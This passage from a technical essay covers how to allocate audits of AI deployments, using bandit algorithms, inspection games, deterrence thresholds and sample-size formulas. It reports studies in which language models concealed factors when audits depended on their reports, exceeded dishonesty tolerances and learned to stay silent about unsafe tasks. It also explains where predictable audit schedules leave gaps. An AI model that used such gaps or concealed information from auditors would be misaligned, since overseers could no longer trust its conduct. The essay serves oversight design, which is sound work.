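3. Audit the channel with the highest score, or the top few if there is capacity for several.
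4. Update the counts and return to step 2.

The second term grows slowly while a channel goes unaudited, so the auditor never permanently rules out a channel. If harm matters more than the number of findings, the auditor can multiply each score by the channel's harm.

With 40 channels and two audits a week, step 1 alone takes 20 weeks. A channel with one clean audit then scores about 2.7, nearly all of it credit for uncertainty. A channel with three findings in three audits scores only about 2.6, so the auditor would return to a channel that looked clean before the worst one found so far. For at least the first year, the rule differs little from auditing the channels in turn.

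The regret bound is also uninformative at this scale. With two channels whose rates are 10% and 30%, UCB1's full bound after 100 audits is about 185 findings, but an auditor who chose the wrong channel every time would lose only 20. The bound doesn't fall below the worst possible loss until about 1,460 audits. The theorem therefore can't show that UCB1 performs well over 100 audits, although it may.

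### When old findings stop counting

UCB1 adapts slowly when violation rates change because it averages over all past audits. If a channel has no findings in 20 audits and then two in the next four, its average is 8%, even though the rate over those last four audits is 50%.

A sliding-window rule calculates findings, m and the credit for uncertainty from only the most recent audits, and it returns to any channel with no audit in the window. A discounted rule multiplies every old count by a factor such as 0.9 each week before adding the new results, so older results gradually count for less. Garivier and Moulines proved the bounds in the table for both rules in 2011. To get these bounds, the auditor has to set the window or discount factor based on how many changes to expect, which is rarely known.

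The window should match how long a finding stays informative. In the earlier example, that was days for the fast channel and months for the slow one. But with 40 channels and two audits a week, a 20-week window holds an average of one audit per channel, and a weekly discount of 0.9 leaves the equivalent of half an audit per channel. With so little data, an auditor can't discard old findings quickly and still learn each channel's violation rate.

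Pooling similar channels helps more than a better formula would. If the auditor sorts the 40 channels into five groups of eight, 20 weeks of audits provide eight results per group. All eight would be clean only 6% of the time for a group with a 30% violation rate, compared with 66% of the time for a group with a 5% rate. A single audit of one channel with a 30% rate would be clean 70% of the time. Pooled results can mask a bad channel in a good group, so the groups should contain channels with similar models, customers and safeguards.

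### Rates that follow no pattern, and channels that overlap

EXP3 makes no assumption about how rates change. Golovin, Faulkner and Krause (2010), in *Online Distributed Sensor Selection*, describe it as follows:

1. Give every channel a weight of 1.
2. With probability γ, pick a channel uniformly at random. Otherwise pick one with probability proportional to its weight.
3. If the audit earns a reward r, such as 1 for a finding, multiply that channel's weight by exp(ηr/p), where p was the overall probability of picking it and η sets the speed of learning.
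4. Repeat from step 2.

Dividing by p corrects for how seldom the auditor visits a channel. With 40 channels, γ = 0.2 and η = 0.005, a finding raises a channel's weight by 5% if the channel had a 10% chance of an audit, and nearly triples it if the chance was 0.5%.

For 40 channels and 40 audits, the bound on the shortfall is about 77 findings even without its constant, while a perfect auditor could make at most 40 findings. Reducing the guaranteed shortfall to 0.1 findings per audit would take nearly 15,000 audits, or over 140 years at two a week. These guarantees are therefore nearly worthless for site visits, but they could be useful for automated review, since a program that checks individual API records could complete that many audits in an afternoon.

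The benchmark also sets a low standard. If a violation alternates between two endpoints and spends half its time at each, always auditing the best single endpoint catches it half the time. An auditor with zero regret could therefore miss the violation half the time.

When several audits can expose the same violation, a simple approach would treat each possible set of audits as a separate option. The number of options soon becomes unmanageable. Golovin and colleagues describe an earlier method by Streeter and Golovin that turns the greedy rule into a learning rule:

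1. Run k separate copies of EXP3, one for each audit in the round.
2. Let each copy choose a record to audit.
3. Credit the first copy with everything its audit finds, the second with whatever its audit adds to that, and so on.
4. Update each copy with its own credit and start the next round.

If the first audit exposes violations by accounts 1 and 2, and the second exposes violations by accounts 2 and 3, the second copy gets credit only for account 3. Over time, it learns to choose records that complement the first copy's choices. The guarantee requires diminishing returns in every round. Its benchmark is 63% of the best fixed set's value, the same share that the greedy rule guarantees when the objective is known. With two audits a round, the regret bound is twice that of a single EXP3, so it is even less informative over a few dozen rounds.

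### Learning where to point the sniffers

The wireless research described earlier also covers the case where nobody knows in advance how active the users are. With 25 sniffers and three radio channels, there are about 847 billion ways to tune the sniffers, far too many to try one by one. *Sequential Learning for Optimal Monitoring of Multi-channel Wireless Networks* (Arora, Szepesvári and Zheng, 2011) uses the fact that different tunings share users, so the results of one also help estimate the value of others. Its two learning rules have regret that grows only logarithmically with time, with a term that grows more slowly than the number of possible tunings.

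Each decision in those rules requires solving an NP-hard assignment problem. *Approximate Online Learning for Passive Monitoring of Multi-channel Wireless Networks* instead uses approximate versions of EXP3 and of a rule that sometimes explores at random. These scale better, and their regret still grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall goes to zero.

Constant retuning also adds switching costs. *Sequential Learning for Multi-Channel Wireless Network Monitoring With Channel Switching Costs* (Le, Szepesvári and Zheng, 2014) gives a method that keeps regret logarithmic while limiting the total switching cost to the order of log log t, where t is the number of rounds. Because log log t grows only from 1.5 at 100 rounds to 2.6 at a million, the sniffers almost stop changing channels. This would suit an audit team that needs weeks of clearance for each site, provided that violation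 rates are stable. If the rates change, the team will be slow to find out because it rarely moves to another site.

An auditor could use the idea of sharing information between overlapping records, but the regret bounds apply to AI audits only if the same assumptions hold.

### No violation, or not enough time?

Even when auditors visit a channel, a clean audit can mean either that there was no violation or that the auditor stopped too early. *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* (Montanari, Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) studies a general problem with this structure. In each round, a decision maker divides a budget among several options. An option succeeds only if it is active that round and its share of the budget exceeds a random threshold. The decision maker learns the threshold after a success, but doesn't know which condition failed after a failure.

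In an audit, the budget could be hours, an active option could be a channel with a violation, and the threshold could be the time needed to find it. The probability of finding a violation within x hours is q × G(x), where q is the chance that a violation exists and G(x) is the chance of finding it within x hours if it does. If 10% of one-day audits find a violation, q could be 10% if audits catch every violation, or 20% if they catch half. The times at which auditors found the violations help distinguish these cases. If they found them all in the first hour, longer audits would probably add little, but if they were still finding some at the end of the day, there are probably more to find.

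The method, RA-UCB, works in four steps:

1. Give each option the whole budget for a few rounds.
2. In each later round, choose one option in turn. Assume the best plausible values for it and the worst plausible values for the others.
3. Divide the budget in the best way under those assumptions, which gives the chosen option extra time.
4. Update the estimates for that option only, then move to the next.

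To estimate thresholds, the method uses only successes that needed less than a fixed budget. An auditor could do the same by recording how far into an audit each finding occurred and comparing only those from, say, the first four hours. Otherwise, channels with longer audits would seem to have violations that take longer to find, because short audits can't produce late findings.

The benchmark is the best fixed division of the budget for someone who knows all the rates. Montanari and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method can fall short of this benchmark by at least √(nT)/32 successes over n channels and T rounds, or about two successes for 40 channels and 100 rounds. The shortfall, or regret, of RA-UCB grows roughly as √T. That result requires stable rates and a best division that gives every channel at least a known minimum, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who should ignore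 most channels. With 40 channels and a plan for 40 weekly rounds, the first step of RA-UCB alone would take 120 weeks.

Montanari and colleagues' main experiment used records from an online learning platform. The algorithm divided 700 seconds among 20 quiz questions for each of 1,000 students in turn, and it received the response time for a question only if the student answered correctly in the time allowed. A second experiment divided advertising impressions among campaigns. They report that both experiments supported the theory, but the main experiment's 1,000 rounds of 20 results each provided much more feedback than a team of site auditors would have.

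### Noticing that many channels have changed

Auditors sometimes need to know only whether conditions have worsened across many channels, perhaps to decide whether to pause a release. In *Offloading and Managing Change in Cloud-Assisted Machine Learning Systems*, Beytur (2026) studied this problem for a small AI model running on many devices. A larger model on a server can check one device's answer at a time. The aim is to raise an alarm once accuracy has fallen by a set amount on more than a target fraction of the devices.

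Both proposed detectors use a running total of evidence called a CUSUM. Suppose a device's accuracy was 90% and the alarm is meant to detect a fall to 80%. Each wrong answer adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, and each correct answer subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12. The total never falls below zero, so a long good record can't offset evidence of a later decline.

One detector keeps a separate total for every device. If the alarm requires more than ten bad devices, this detector checks the device with the eleventh-highest total, because the top ten already look bad and the alarm depends on finding one more. The other checks devices at random and keeps a single total for the whole population and an estimate of the fraction affected.

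Beytur derives approximate detection delays for the detector that keeps separate totals and for a version of the pooled detector that knows the true fraction of affected devices. For 100 devices that start at 90% accuracy, with a fall of ten points, a target fraction of 10%, and an average of at least 1,000 checks between false alarms, the detector with separate totals needs about 1,200 checks. The pooled detector needs about 800 if half the devices are affected, but about 12,000 if only 20% are. It is slower still when it has to estimate the fraction, especially if the fraction is close to the target.

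Simulations with 50 devices showed the same pattern. Separate totals were faster when 20% of devices were affected, and the pooled total was faster when half were. The delay for separate totals grew roughly in proportion to the number of devices, while the pooled delay hardly changed.

Two further tests used real classifiers on simulated populations of 100 devices. In one, new kinds of attack reduced the accuracy of network intrusion detectors by about 30%. When 10% of the devices were affected at the start, a method that checked devices in turn and kept its evidence about each one detected the change fastest. In the other test, cameras gradually became dirty, and the increasing blur reduced the average accuracy of their image classifiers from 94% to 57%. Every detection method was slower than with a sudden change because the evidence built up unevenly.

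These experiments come closer to AI auditing than the wireless work because they monitor AI models, but they measure wrong answers rather than violations. They also assume the auditor knows each device's original accuracy and can trust the larger model's answers. At two audits a week, 800 checks would take nearly eight years, so the method suits only automated checks that can be run often.

### Sizing the exploration reserve

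When audits are expensive and there are only a few dozen rounds, a simpler safeguard is an *exploration reserve*, a part of audit capacity assigned at random whatever the auditor currently believes. Suppose the reserve is two audits a week across 40 channels. Each channel gets one reserve audit every 20 weeks on average, but some will wait longer. A channel's chance of being missed is 38/40 in any week and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, over 20 weeks. About 14 of the 40 channels will therefore have had no reserve audit after 20 weeks.

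A random rotation fixes this without extra audits. The auditor shuffles the 40 channels, audits two a week, and reshuffles after 20 weeks, so every channel gets exactly one visit per cycle. The longest possible gap is 39 weeks, for a channel that comes first in one cycle and last in the next. If the auditor picks channels independently each week, the gap has no upper limit, and 13% of channels go 40 weeks without a visit.

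The disadvantage of the rotation is that an operator audited in week 1 knows that the reserve won't return before week 21. If operators might exploit this, the auditor can add a few independent picks so that any channel could be audited in any week.

To size the reserve, the auditor first decides the longest period L, in weeks, that a channel should go without a visit. A rotation with n channels needs n/L audits a week to visit each channel once per cycle. With independent picks, keeping each channel's chance of being missed for L weeks below ε takes

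n × (1 − ε^(1/L))

audits a week. For 40 channels, 20 weeks and a 5% chance, that is 5.6, so the auditor needs six a week, compared with two for the rotation. If reshuffling makes the gap between cycles too long, the auditor can keep the same order each time, at the cost of making it easier to predict.

An audit can also miss the violation. If the auditor wants three chances to find it within 20 weeks, the rotation must include six audits a week.

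Suppose an auditor has ten audits a week, and targeted audits produce a finding 30% of the time while random ones produce one 5% of the time. Moving two audits from targeting to the random reserve reduces the expected findings from 3.0 a week to 2.5, a 17% drop. That loss seems acceptable, since the 30% rate depends on estimates that will go out of date without the reserve. But an auditor with only two audits a week would have none left for targeting. Accepting longer gaps, pooling channels or using checks that take less effort for the reserve would free some capacity.

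If rates are stable, the reserve can shrink as the estimates improve. If they change, it should stay.

### Signs that the learning has failed

The clearest warning that the estimates may be wrong is that random audits produce findings more often than targeted ones. A small difference could be chance. Suppose 10% of targeted audits produce a finding, and the auditor does 26 random audits in a quarter. If the random audits have the same 10% rate, the chance of four or more findings is 26%, but the chance of six or more is only 4%, so six would be a good reason to rebuild the estimates. An auditor who targets serious but rare violations should compare the harm caught instead, since random audits may find many more minor violations.

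A table of estimated violation rates can hide channels with no recent data. An estimate of 2% might come from 50 audits last month or from one audit and a guess two years ago. Putting the date of the last audit and the number of recent audits next to each estimate shows the difference. Any channel with no audit in the chosen window should go to the front of the next rotation.

An estimate may barely change because the auditor has stopped visiting the channel, or has given the starting guess so much weight that new results hardly count. If the starting guess is 1% and carries the weight of 1,000 audits, finding violations in five of the next ten audits raises the estimate only to about 1.5%. An estimate can also stay at zero because the records the auditor reads contain no trace of the violation. Planting a harmless test violation would show whether the audit can find one.

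## Allocating audits when the audited party reacts

Learning rules treat the violation rate as a property of the channel, which is wrong when violators choose channels based on where the auditor looks. A low estimated rate then leads the auditor to visit less often, which makes the channel more attractive to violators.

In game theory, the violation rate depends on the audit policy. AI auditing has features of two kinds of games. In an *inspection game*, the inspector would rather not spend resources on an inspection, and the other party would rather break the rule if no one is inspecting. In a *security game*, a defender has too few guards to protect every target, and an attacker picks a target after studying how the guards are usually deployed.

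### One channel

Suppose a violation is worth g to the violator, and being caught costs L compared with getting away with it. L includes the lost gain and any fine, closed account or damaged reputation. If the auditor catches a violation with probability p, violating is worth

g − pL

on average, and complying is worth zero. The violation stops paying when pL ≥ g, so with perfect audits the *deterrence threshold* is g/L. If each audit has a detection probability of d, the threshold rises to g/(dL). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and detects 80% of the faults in them, so p is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. It recommends better detection or targeting over more auditors. But inspecting ten controls would raise p to 40%, exactly as perfect detection would, so the choice depends on which is cheaper.

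With g = 0.6 and L = 2, the threshold is 30%. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1 unit, an undetected violation costs 5, and a detected one costs nothing. If the other party always complies, the auditor does better by not auditing, but then the other party does better by violating. If the other party always violates, the auditor always audits, and then the other party does better by complying. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random, with the auditor auditing 30% of the time and the other party violating 20% of the time. At that violation rate, the expected loss an audit prevents equals the cost of the audit (0.2 × 5 = 1). The auditor loses 1 unit per period on average.

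When L doubles to 4 in this game, the auditor cuts the audit rate to 15%, and the violation rate stays at 20% because it depends only on the auditor's costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect when one AI model produces answers and another checks them. Heavier penalties for the first model weaken the second's incentive to check.

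The auditor does much better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If the auditor announces a 31% chance of an audit and sticks to it, the audited party does better by complying, and the auditor loses 0.31 units per period instead of 1. Sticking to that rate is hard because every audit looks like a waste once everyone complies. A contract or a law can help by fixing the rate.

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, apply this leader-and-follower structure to regulators and AI companies. They cite a general result that the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Their framework is theoretical, but they mention a security game used to schedule US Federal Air Marshals.

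Announcing 31% rather than 30% avoids a tie, where lying and telling the truth are equally good for the audited party. In one example in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the threshold is 25%. An auditor who announces slightly more than that earns nearly 1.875 units, but at exactly 25% everyone might lie, leaving the auditor with 0.25.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

Deterrence depends on the audit rate that a violator expects. If the true rate is 30% but the violator believes it is 20%, violating seems worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a concealed policy deters no more than a published one at the same expected cost. They make the strong assumption that nobody overestimates the rate. If violators do overestimate it, secrecy increases deterrence without additional audits, at least until they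 learn the true rate from experience.

The timing has to stay secret, though. A fixed rotation with visits in weeks 1, 4 and 7 of every ten averages a 30% audit rate, but leaves seven weeks in which the audited party knows that violating will still bring the full 0.6. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing groups of AI agents at random as well as in response to warning signs, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

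An auditor can draw a schedule that matches the published probabilities exactly:

1. Shuffle the channels and lay their audit probabilities end to end along a line.
2. Pick a random starting point between 0 and 1.
3. Audit the channels that contain that point, that point plus 1, plus 2, and so on to the end of the line.

If the probabilities sum to 6, this always gives 6 audits. If they sum to 0.40, it gives one audit 40% of the time and none otherwise. Outsiders can later compare the record with the promise. At 0.40 a week, an auditor should do about 20 audits in 50 weeks, so only 10 would be good evidence of a broken promise.

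Long violations are easier to deter than short ones. Suppose a violation takes four weeks, yields its gain of 0.6 only at the end, and is visible to an audit throughout. The auditor needs a 30% chance of catching it over the four weeks, and auditing at a weekly rate of only 8.5% (1 − 0.7^(1/4)) achieves this. A forbidden training run may last that long, but a forbidden API request is over in seconds, so deterring it depends on records the auditor can check later.

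### Three channels and too few audits

Suppose violations in three channels bring gains (g) of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss (L) is 2 in each, and audits are perfect. The threshold audit rates, g/L, are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so full deterrence takes 0.50 audits a week, but the auditor has capacity for only 0.40. The table compares cutting every audit rate (p) by a fifth with setting the rates so that the remaining gain, g − pL, is equal in all three channels.

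| Channel | Gain | Threshold | Rate after the cut | Gain left | Equalising rate | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.067 |

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* uses a method called water-filling to minimize the largest remaining gain. The auditor first puts 0.15 on channel 1, which lowers its gain to 0.3, the same as channel 2's. The auditor then adds 0.10 to each of channels 1 and 2, which lowers both gains to 0.1, the same as channel 3's, and splits the last 0.05 equally among all three channels.

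Neither plan stops someone who acts on any positive gain. Equalising helps when something the auditor hasn't counted, such as effort or unease, makes violating less attractive. If this lowers the gain from violating by 0.1, no channel is worth violating under the equalised plan, but channel 1 still is after the uniform cut.

If each channel has its own potential violator who can't move, it may be better to give up on deterring one of them. Putting 0.30 on channel 1, 0.05 on channel 3 and the last 0.05 on channel 2 deters two of the three. But a single violator who can move will go to channel 2, where the remaining gain is 0.2 and the chance of being caught is 5%. That could still be acceptable if a violation does the least harm on channel 2. The auditor needs to know whether violators can move before choosing a plan.

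### When violators switch channels

*Displacement* happens when violations move to other channels in response to audits. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's running example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure for 0.3 or fake a statement of assets for 0.2. Being caught costs another 2. If the lender catches 5% of either kind of fake, faking assets has the lowest expected cost, 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant chooses it. Raising the rate for assets alone to 40% brings that cost to 1.0, so the applicant switches to faking income, which still costs only 0.4. Earning the credential becomes the best choice only when the rates reach 20% for assets and 15% for income.

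The two increases deter the applicant only when made together. This is the opposite of the diminishing returns that the greedy rule needs in maximum coverage. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the allocation problem is NP-hard when violators can use overlapping sets of channels and the auditor has a hard cap on inspections, even if each violator has only two channels. If the auditor can bring k channels up to their thresholds, it must choose the k that include every usable channel for as many violators as possible. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result. With few channels, a computer can still find the exact answer.

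The problem is much easier to solve if the auditor pays a price for each inspection and has no cap, at least when the only aim is to deter. Closing one channel can then only make closing another more worthwhile, and fast methods exist for such problems. An auditor with a fixed staff could try different prices and use the plan closest to capacity. But a small change in price might move the plan from five audits to twelve, and no price would produce a plan in between.

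Displacement can also happen within a company's own paperwork. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes choosing research claims for verification by lottery, so that a laboratory can't avoid checks by presenting its strongest claims as lower-tier ones. The exploration reserve similarly selects channels at random, which lets the auditor notice displacement. If targeted audits of one endpoint increase and random audits of similar endpoints then find more violations, violations have probably moved. These papers don't measure how much AI misuse moves between channels, so an auditor has to treat displacement as a real possibility of unknown size.

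### Many violators with different gains

If violators stay in their own channels, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's rule is to put the next unit of auditing where it deters the group of violators most valuable to deter, which may not be where the largest gains are. Suppose 100 customers of endpoint X could gain between 0 and 1 by violating, spread evenly, and 60 customers of endpoint Y could gain between 0 and 0.3. With L = 2, raising an audit rate by one percentage point deters everyone within the next 0.02 of gain, which is two customers at X but four at Y. The auditor should therefore start with Y and continue until its audit rate reaches 15%.

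The rule also requires that larger gains be no more common than smaller ones. If all of Y's customers could gain exactly 0.3, the first 14 points would deter nobody and the fifteenth would deter everyone.

Violators also differ in how much they would lose if caught. If a violator gains 0.3 from a violation, a 10% audit rate deters anyone who would lose at least 3. That may include a company with a large contract but not a customer who can open another account for free. Deterring that customer may take more audits than it is worth, so some violations can remain even at the best audit rate.

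An auditor who doesn't know the gains can try different rates and watch the results, but this is slow because deterred customers look the same as customers who never wanted to violate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that regret grows as √T over T rounds if gains are spread smoothly and violators can't switch channels. If gains bunch at particular values, regret can grow as T^(2/3) even with one channel. With their general method for m channels, it grows roughly as T^((m+1)/(m+2)). After 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these come to about 32, 100 and, for three channels, 250. For ten channels, the general bound applies only after a trillion rounds. Estimating gains from outside evidence, such as what customers would pay for the forbidden service, is more realistic. The paper's proofs and simulations concern applicants who fake information, and it contains no test on AI deployments.

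### Auditing what people declare

Some AI rules depend on a declaration, such as the purpose of an account or the size of a training run. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang work out how often to audit each possible declaration. Suppose customers can claim one of three access tiers, worth 1, 2 and 3 to them, and the penalties for false claims are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A customer entitled only to tier 1 gets 1 by telling the truth. If the auditor checks a share p of tier 2 claims, falsely claiming tier 2 is worth 2 − 3.5p on average, so auditing 28.6% of those claims removes any gain from lying. For tier 3, the auditor needs to check 44.4%. Nobody gains by falsely claiming tier 1, so the auditor can ignore those claims.

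Making everyone honest may cost more than it is worth. If the auditor ignores tier 2 claims and audits just over 22% of tier 3 claims, customers entitled to tier 2 stay honest and only those in tier 1 lie. The algorithm compares plans like these:

1. Choose the lowest tier whose customers will tell the truth, and the tier that everyone below it will falsely claim.
2. Set the audit rates so that this false claim pays slightly more than any other, but not enough to tempt the honest tiers.
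3. Calculate the auditor's payoff, assuming customers settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor.
4. Repeat for every pair of tiers and keep the best plan.

The auditor can get as close to the best possible payoff as desired, and the computing time grows only with the square of the number of tiers. If the mix of customers is unknown and changes each round, a version of EXP3 that chooses among the same plans has regret that grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds.

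The method assumes that customers know the audit rates, that an audit always exposes a false claim and never flags a true one, and that the penalty is at least as large as the benefit claimed. It also assumes that there are so many customers that no single one affects the totals. The algorithm maximises the auditor's payoff, which includes income from fines. This is a poor aim for a safety auditor, who might then profit from violations. A second version maximises total welfare instead, in which the fines cancel out.

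### When audits accuse the innocent

Das, Yu and Zhang prove that if audits are error-free, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a different conclusion because they allow for false accusations.

Suppose an auditor oversees 100 accounts. Ninety are honest, and the other ten violate whenever the audit rate is below the deterrence threshold of 30%. An audit of an honest account has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging it. With no audits, the auditor makes ten errors by missing all ten violators. At a 30% audit rate, nobody violates, and the only errors are the honest accounts wrongly flagged, 5.4 on average (90 × 0.3 × 0.2). Raising the rate to 60% deters nobody else and doubles the wrongful flags to 10.8, which is more errors than with no audits.

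This example counts a wrongful flag and a missed violation as equally bad. If a violation could help someone build a weapon, auditing at 60% would be far better than not auditing, but still worse than auditing at 30%. The peak is so sharp only because all ten potential violators have the same threshold. An auditor who is unsure of the threshold has reason to audit at a rate somewhat above it, since a rate just below it lets all ten violate.

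False accusations also affect the choice between more audits and harsher penalties. A 30% audit rate with a penalty of 2 deters as much as a 3% rate with a penalty of 20. A company that doesn't bear the harm to wrongly accused customers prefers the second because it requires fewer audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that someone who counts that harm should prefer milder penalties and more audits.

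### Violations that nobody chose

A broken safeguard or a mislabelled job can violate a rule without anyone gaining from it. The deterrence threshold for such a violation is zero, so an auditor who cares only about deterrence would never look for it. In the equalised plan above, channel 3 gets an audit once every 60 weeks on average, so a fault there could go unnoticed for over a year.

Penalties can still reduce accidents by discouraging operators from skipping safety checks, but they can't deter a fault that nobody suspects. For accidents, the earlier objective of maximising the harm that audits catch is a better guide. The same audit can deter violations and catch accidents, so a reasonable plan sets each channel's audit rate at the higher of its deterrence threshold and the rate its likely accidents justify. If accidents are common, auditing above the threshold catches more of them, a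 benefit that the example of the 100 accounts leaves out.

### Penalties for AI agents

It isn't obvious what an AI agent loses when it is penalised, whereas a customer can lose an account and a company can lose money. If a model's weights are fixed, a penalty can't change its behaviour unless the model receives information about the penalty and responds to it. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't claim that the model reasons about rewards. They trained a small coding model together with a checking model and kept adjusting the rewards for both, because fixed rewards led to no stable outcome. This reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52%.

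Language models respond to penalties less reliably when they have to work out the consequences themselves. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how models report the factors behind an answer. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each choice, models overwhelmingly concealed factors if auditing was proportional to what they reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth if auditing did not depend on the report. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. In a separate calculation of ideal responses, making 10% of the auditing independent of the report was enough for truthful reporting in 98.4% of cases. An auditor who relies on companies' own risk declarations should therefore keep some audits that do not depend on those declarations.

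Two other experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that violators act on careful calculation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a group. Allowing punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but language model agents of every size contributed slightly less when punishment was allowed. The players punished each other, so the result is only indirect evidence about audits. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a language model merchant told to stay just within a tolerance for dishonesty. The merchant far exceeded the tolerance, ruined its reputation and harmed consumers much more than it would have with an exact calculation. An agent that calculates badly may therefore be easier to catch but do more harm before it is caught.

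The simple threshold also implies that only the product of audit probability and penalty matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found otherwise for models trained with reinforcement learning. With the expected fine held constant, each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the rate at which a judge preferred the trained model's answers by 3.9 percentage points. Auditing 2% of outputs with a fine of 50 gave a rate of 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% without audits. The likely reason is that a model learns from the fines it receives during training, and rare fines give it too few examples.

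### Where to audit agents that learn

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) tests how the placement of audits affects learning when the cost stays the same. The simulated agents work in teams, and several agents witness each task. Any witness can stop an unsafe task by reporting it, but the whole team then loses the reward for completing it. Agents trained without audits therefore learn to stay silent. The auditor then starts auditing each agent with a set probability and fines those who stayed silent about unsafe tasks.

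A simplified case shows how the division of fines between groups can affect whether they report. Suppose group A witnesses unsafe tasks worth 10 to the team, and so does group B. Tasks worth 8 have witnesses in both groups, so the total is 12. The auditor can impose expected fines totaling 13, so the team does better if everyone reports than if everyone stays silent. If the expected fine is 6.5 for each group, neither learns to report, because while one group is silent, the other's silence earns the team 10 and costs it only 6.5. If the expected fines are 10.5 for A and 2.5 for B, A learns to report whatever B does. A's reports stop the shared tasks, so B's silence now earns only 2, which is less than its fine, and B learns to report too.

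Casheekar and Tangirala built one allocation by ordering the groups this way. They compared it with equal probabilities for every agent and with "coalition audits", which make the expected fines as large as possible relative to what any set of agents could earn by staying silent together. All three had the same audit budget and total expected fines, and each was run 192 times across 24 arrangements of agents and tasks. A run counted as recovered if the agents completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

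| Placement of audits | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One group after another | 57.41% | 22 |
| Coalition audits | 99.62% | 0 |
| Equal probabilities | 99.98% | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows is 42.22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 38 to 46. A variant of coalition audits that also satisfied the ordering condition did almost as well as the first row, at 58.02%. Another variant, which spread the audits more evenly, did no better than equal probabilities. Casheekar and Tangirala caution that the allocations differ in several ways, so the ordering may not be the only cause. With four times the budget, the difference between the first two rows shrank to about one point, which could be due to chance.

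In Casheekar and Tangirala's earlier runs, the ordered allocation left between 40 and 51 of the 64 agents without audits. This suits agents that learn gradually from what happens to their team, but it would work badly against a violator who can see which agents are unaudited and shift activity to them. The auditor also knew which situations were unsafe and which agents had witnessed each task. When they designed the groups and audits using the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, unsafe completions rose from 51% to 66%. The agents were small neural networks in a one-step game, and even the best placement let more than half of the unsafe tasks run.

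## How much a set of audits can show

Casheekar and Tangirala could count the unsafe tasks their audits missed because they had built the simulation. A real auditor has only the audit results and has to decide how much to conclude from a clean one. Veterinary inspectors who certify herds as free of disease have the same problem. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Inspectors therefore calculate how much disease their sample could have missed.

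### When a random sample comes back clean

Suppose a share v of the records contain a violation and the auditor draws n of them at random. If every check is perfect, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − v)ⁿ. To rule out a violation rate of v at 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − v).

Ruling out a violation rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 records with no violations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Dividing 3 by the rate closely approximates the number needed, so ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 records. The 95% describes the method, meaning that an auditor who used it on many endpoints with a 1% violation rate would wrongly clear at most one in 20.

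If a check detects a violation that is present with probability d, the chance of a clean result rises to (1 − dv)ⁿ. An auditor whose checks detect half of the violations therefore needs 598 clean records.

| Situation | Clean records needed to rule out a 1% rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect checks | 299 |
| Checks that find half of the violations | 598 |
| Perfect checks, only 500 records in the log | 225 |
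| Perfect checks, ten records from each account | About 840 |
| Perfect checks, 40 channels with one joint claim | 666 per channel |

The figure for the small log comes from a formula for sampling without replacement. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade”* applies the same formula to consignments of salamanders. Each record the auditor checks and finds clean leaves fewer records that could contain the five violations.

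Records from one account tend to resemble each other, so an auditor learns less from ten records from one customer than from one record from each of ten customers. To correct for this, Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, multiplies the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals sampled from each herd and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten records per account and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The last row adjusts for the number of channels, because each one is another chance to be wrong. If all 40 channels had a rate of 1%, an auditor who checked 299 records in each would wrongly clear about two channels on average.

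The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* adds false alarms to the true findings. If a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of harmless records, a sample of 299 from an endpoint with no violations has only a 0.2% chance of producing no flags. The auditor therefore has to confirm each flag before counting it as a violation.

### Rare violations

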